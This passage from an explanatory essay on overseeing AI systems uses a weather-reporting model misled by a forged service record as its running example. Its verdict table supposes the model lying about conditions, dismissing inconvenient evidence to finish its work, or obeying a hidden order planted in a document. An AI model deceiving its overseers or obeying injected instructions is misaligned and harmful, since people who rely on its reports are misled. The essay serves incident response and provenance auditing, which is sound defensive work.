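If a model later finds its own mistake, the developer should avoid penalizing the admission. If she lowers its reward whenever it writes "I was wrong about the wind", it may admit fewer errors without making fewer. She can instead use the admission to find the fault, then train on new cases of the same kind. As in aviation, this protection should not cover recklessness. A model that identified a serious risk and continued anyway needs correcting, whether or not it reports itself afterwards.

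### One forged record, five verdicts

Suppose the boat-hire firm put its forged service record into a folder that the weather reporter reads. The reporter then told the harbor office there was no wind, and the office let twelve boats leave. Whatever the reporter's state of mind, the overseer should first have the boats called back. She should then block the forged record, save a copy as evidence, and tell everyone who received the report. The table shows what else to do once she knows why the reporter was wrong.

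| Verdict and evidence | The model | The input channel | The people who relied on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blameless:** the record looked genuine and nothing contradicted it | Don't penalize it; keep the case as a test | Confirm service records with the engineer's employer | Correct every report that used the record |
| **Careless:** the engineer wasn't on the staff list, which the reporter never opened | Train it to check documents that could change its answer | Compare signatures with the staff list automatically | Also recheck reports that relied on other unconfirmed records |
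| **Self-serving:** it noticed high waves and explained them away so that it could finish | Have a person approve its reports; train it on cases where the convenient answer is wrong | Send conflicting readings to a person | Also recheck reports in which it dismissed inconvenient evidence |
| **Lying:** it concluded that a gale was blowing and reported calm | Suspend it and look for the motive | Keep investigating the forgery, though it may not have caused the false report | Treat its other reports as unconfirmed wherever the same motive applies |
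| **Hijacked:** it obeyed a hidden order in the record | Restart it without the record; train it not to obey orders in documents | Search other files for the same order; limit what the reporter can do after reading outside documents | Check everything it did after reading the record, not only its weather reports |

The verdict matters most for how widely she has to look for other errors. If the reporter was blameless, the errors are limited to what came from the forged record. If it lied, she can't rely on its other reports either, even those based entirely on genuine inputs. If it was hijacked, it may also have sent messages or changed files unrelated to the weather.

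An overseer will often be unsure whether an AI system lied or was mistaken, since even a good lie detector raises mostly false alarms when lies are rare. In that case, the overseer could limit the system to work that someone else checks. This would protect users during the investigation and, if the system was honest, be less disruptive than a suspension.

The responsibility of the people who relied on the report also depends on what they knew. A harbor office that received an unqualified "no wind" had little reason to doubt it, but one that received "the station's only gauge reads zero" and could see high waves should have asked more questions. In either case, the firm that forged the record bears most of the blame, and whoever let outsiders add files to the folder bears some.

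Checking every document in the folder by telephone would be slow. The evidence committee's draft rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), offers a sensible compromise. Someone who calls a recording fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the recording must then show that it is more likely genuine than not. The reporter could likewise accept routine records until it finds a specific sign of forgery, such as an unknown engineer or an order addressed to AI systems, and then wait for independent confirmation.

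The committee's note adds that a witness vouching for a recording will not ordinarily be enough at that second stage, because the witness "may well think that the item is genuine". A second model that finds the same record convincing doesn't provide independent confirmation either. The committee has kept this draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey said they had dealt with deepfake issues. Overseers of AI systems probably can't wait as long, since planted web pages already mislead chatbots.

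### Withdrawing a false report

To correct the error, the overseer has to find everything that depended on the forged record. The reporter may have saved a note that the gauge was working. Another model may have put "calm conditions" in a weekly summary, and an insurer may have used that summary to set a price. If she deletes only the forged record, the error remains in all of these, and the reporter may read its own note the next day and repeat the mistake.

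She should mark the affected reports as withdrawn instead of silently replacing them. A reader who has already copied one needs to know it was wrong, and a silent replacement would also destroy evidence. The notice should include the false claim and what it affected. The insurer couldn't tell what to recalculate from "Our weather service had an issue."

The overseer should then rerun the work from a point before the record arrived, with the saved note and any summaries based on it removed. The overseer shouldn't replace the forged claim with its opposite. In the earlier example, learning that nobody serviced the gauge today returns the chance of a jam to 30%, which makes wind 58% likely, but it doesn't prove that the gauge has jammed. Until someone checks the gauge or looks at the water, the rerun should therefore report "probably windy, but the gauge is unreliable".

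Suppose 200 reports had the forged record in their context. The overseer withdraws them all, reruns each without the record, and gets a different answer in 30 cases. She can restore most of the other 170, because the remaining evidence still supports them. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so she should run important cases more than once. Some of the 30 may have changed by chance, and she can estimate how many by also rerunning the originals with the record left in.

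Errors are harder to remove once a model has been trained on them. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model that was retrained on true statements stopped favoring the false ones but still answered related questions badly. A developer who trains on a system's past reports could wait until users have had time to challenge them, and record which reports were used to train each model.

### The records this needs

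An overseer can trace a forged record only if the software kept track of where it went. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, published PROV, a general format for recording this. PROV describes entities (such as a document or a report), activities (such as one run of a model), and agents (the people or programs responsible). It also records which entities each activity used and produced. A program can follow these links forward from the forged record to every report that might depend on it, or back from a false report to its inputs.

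For a language model, the record should include

- the full context of each run, including both versions whenever software condenses it;
- the model's version and settings;
- each tool result, with its time and source;
- who or what added each document;
- every note the model saved and every action it took; and
- who received the report.

The software can store a hash of each file along with its name, because the name alone doesn't show whether someone changed the file after the model read it. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. It also makes it easy to find exact copies of a forged record, but not reworded ones.

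In its note, the committee behind Rule 707 tells judges to consider similar information: which records a system keeps, which it deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. An operator who keeps good records for correcting errors would therefore also be better prepared to defend the system's output in court.

These records show that the model had the forged document, but not that the document changed its answer. The overseer has to test that by rerunning the case. The model shouldn't write its own log, because a sincerely mistaken model would log its mistake as fact. Ordinary software should record the events and store the records where neither the model nor outsiders can alter them.

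Keeping full contexts also means keeping any private information users typed. Operators may need to delete that information after a while, which would make some reruns impossible, but they could keep the hashes and links for longer. An overseer who learned of the forgery a year later could then still find out who had received the false report and tell them, even though she could no longer repeat the reporter's work.
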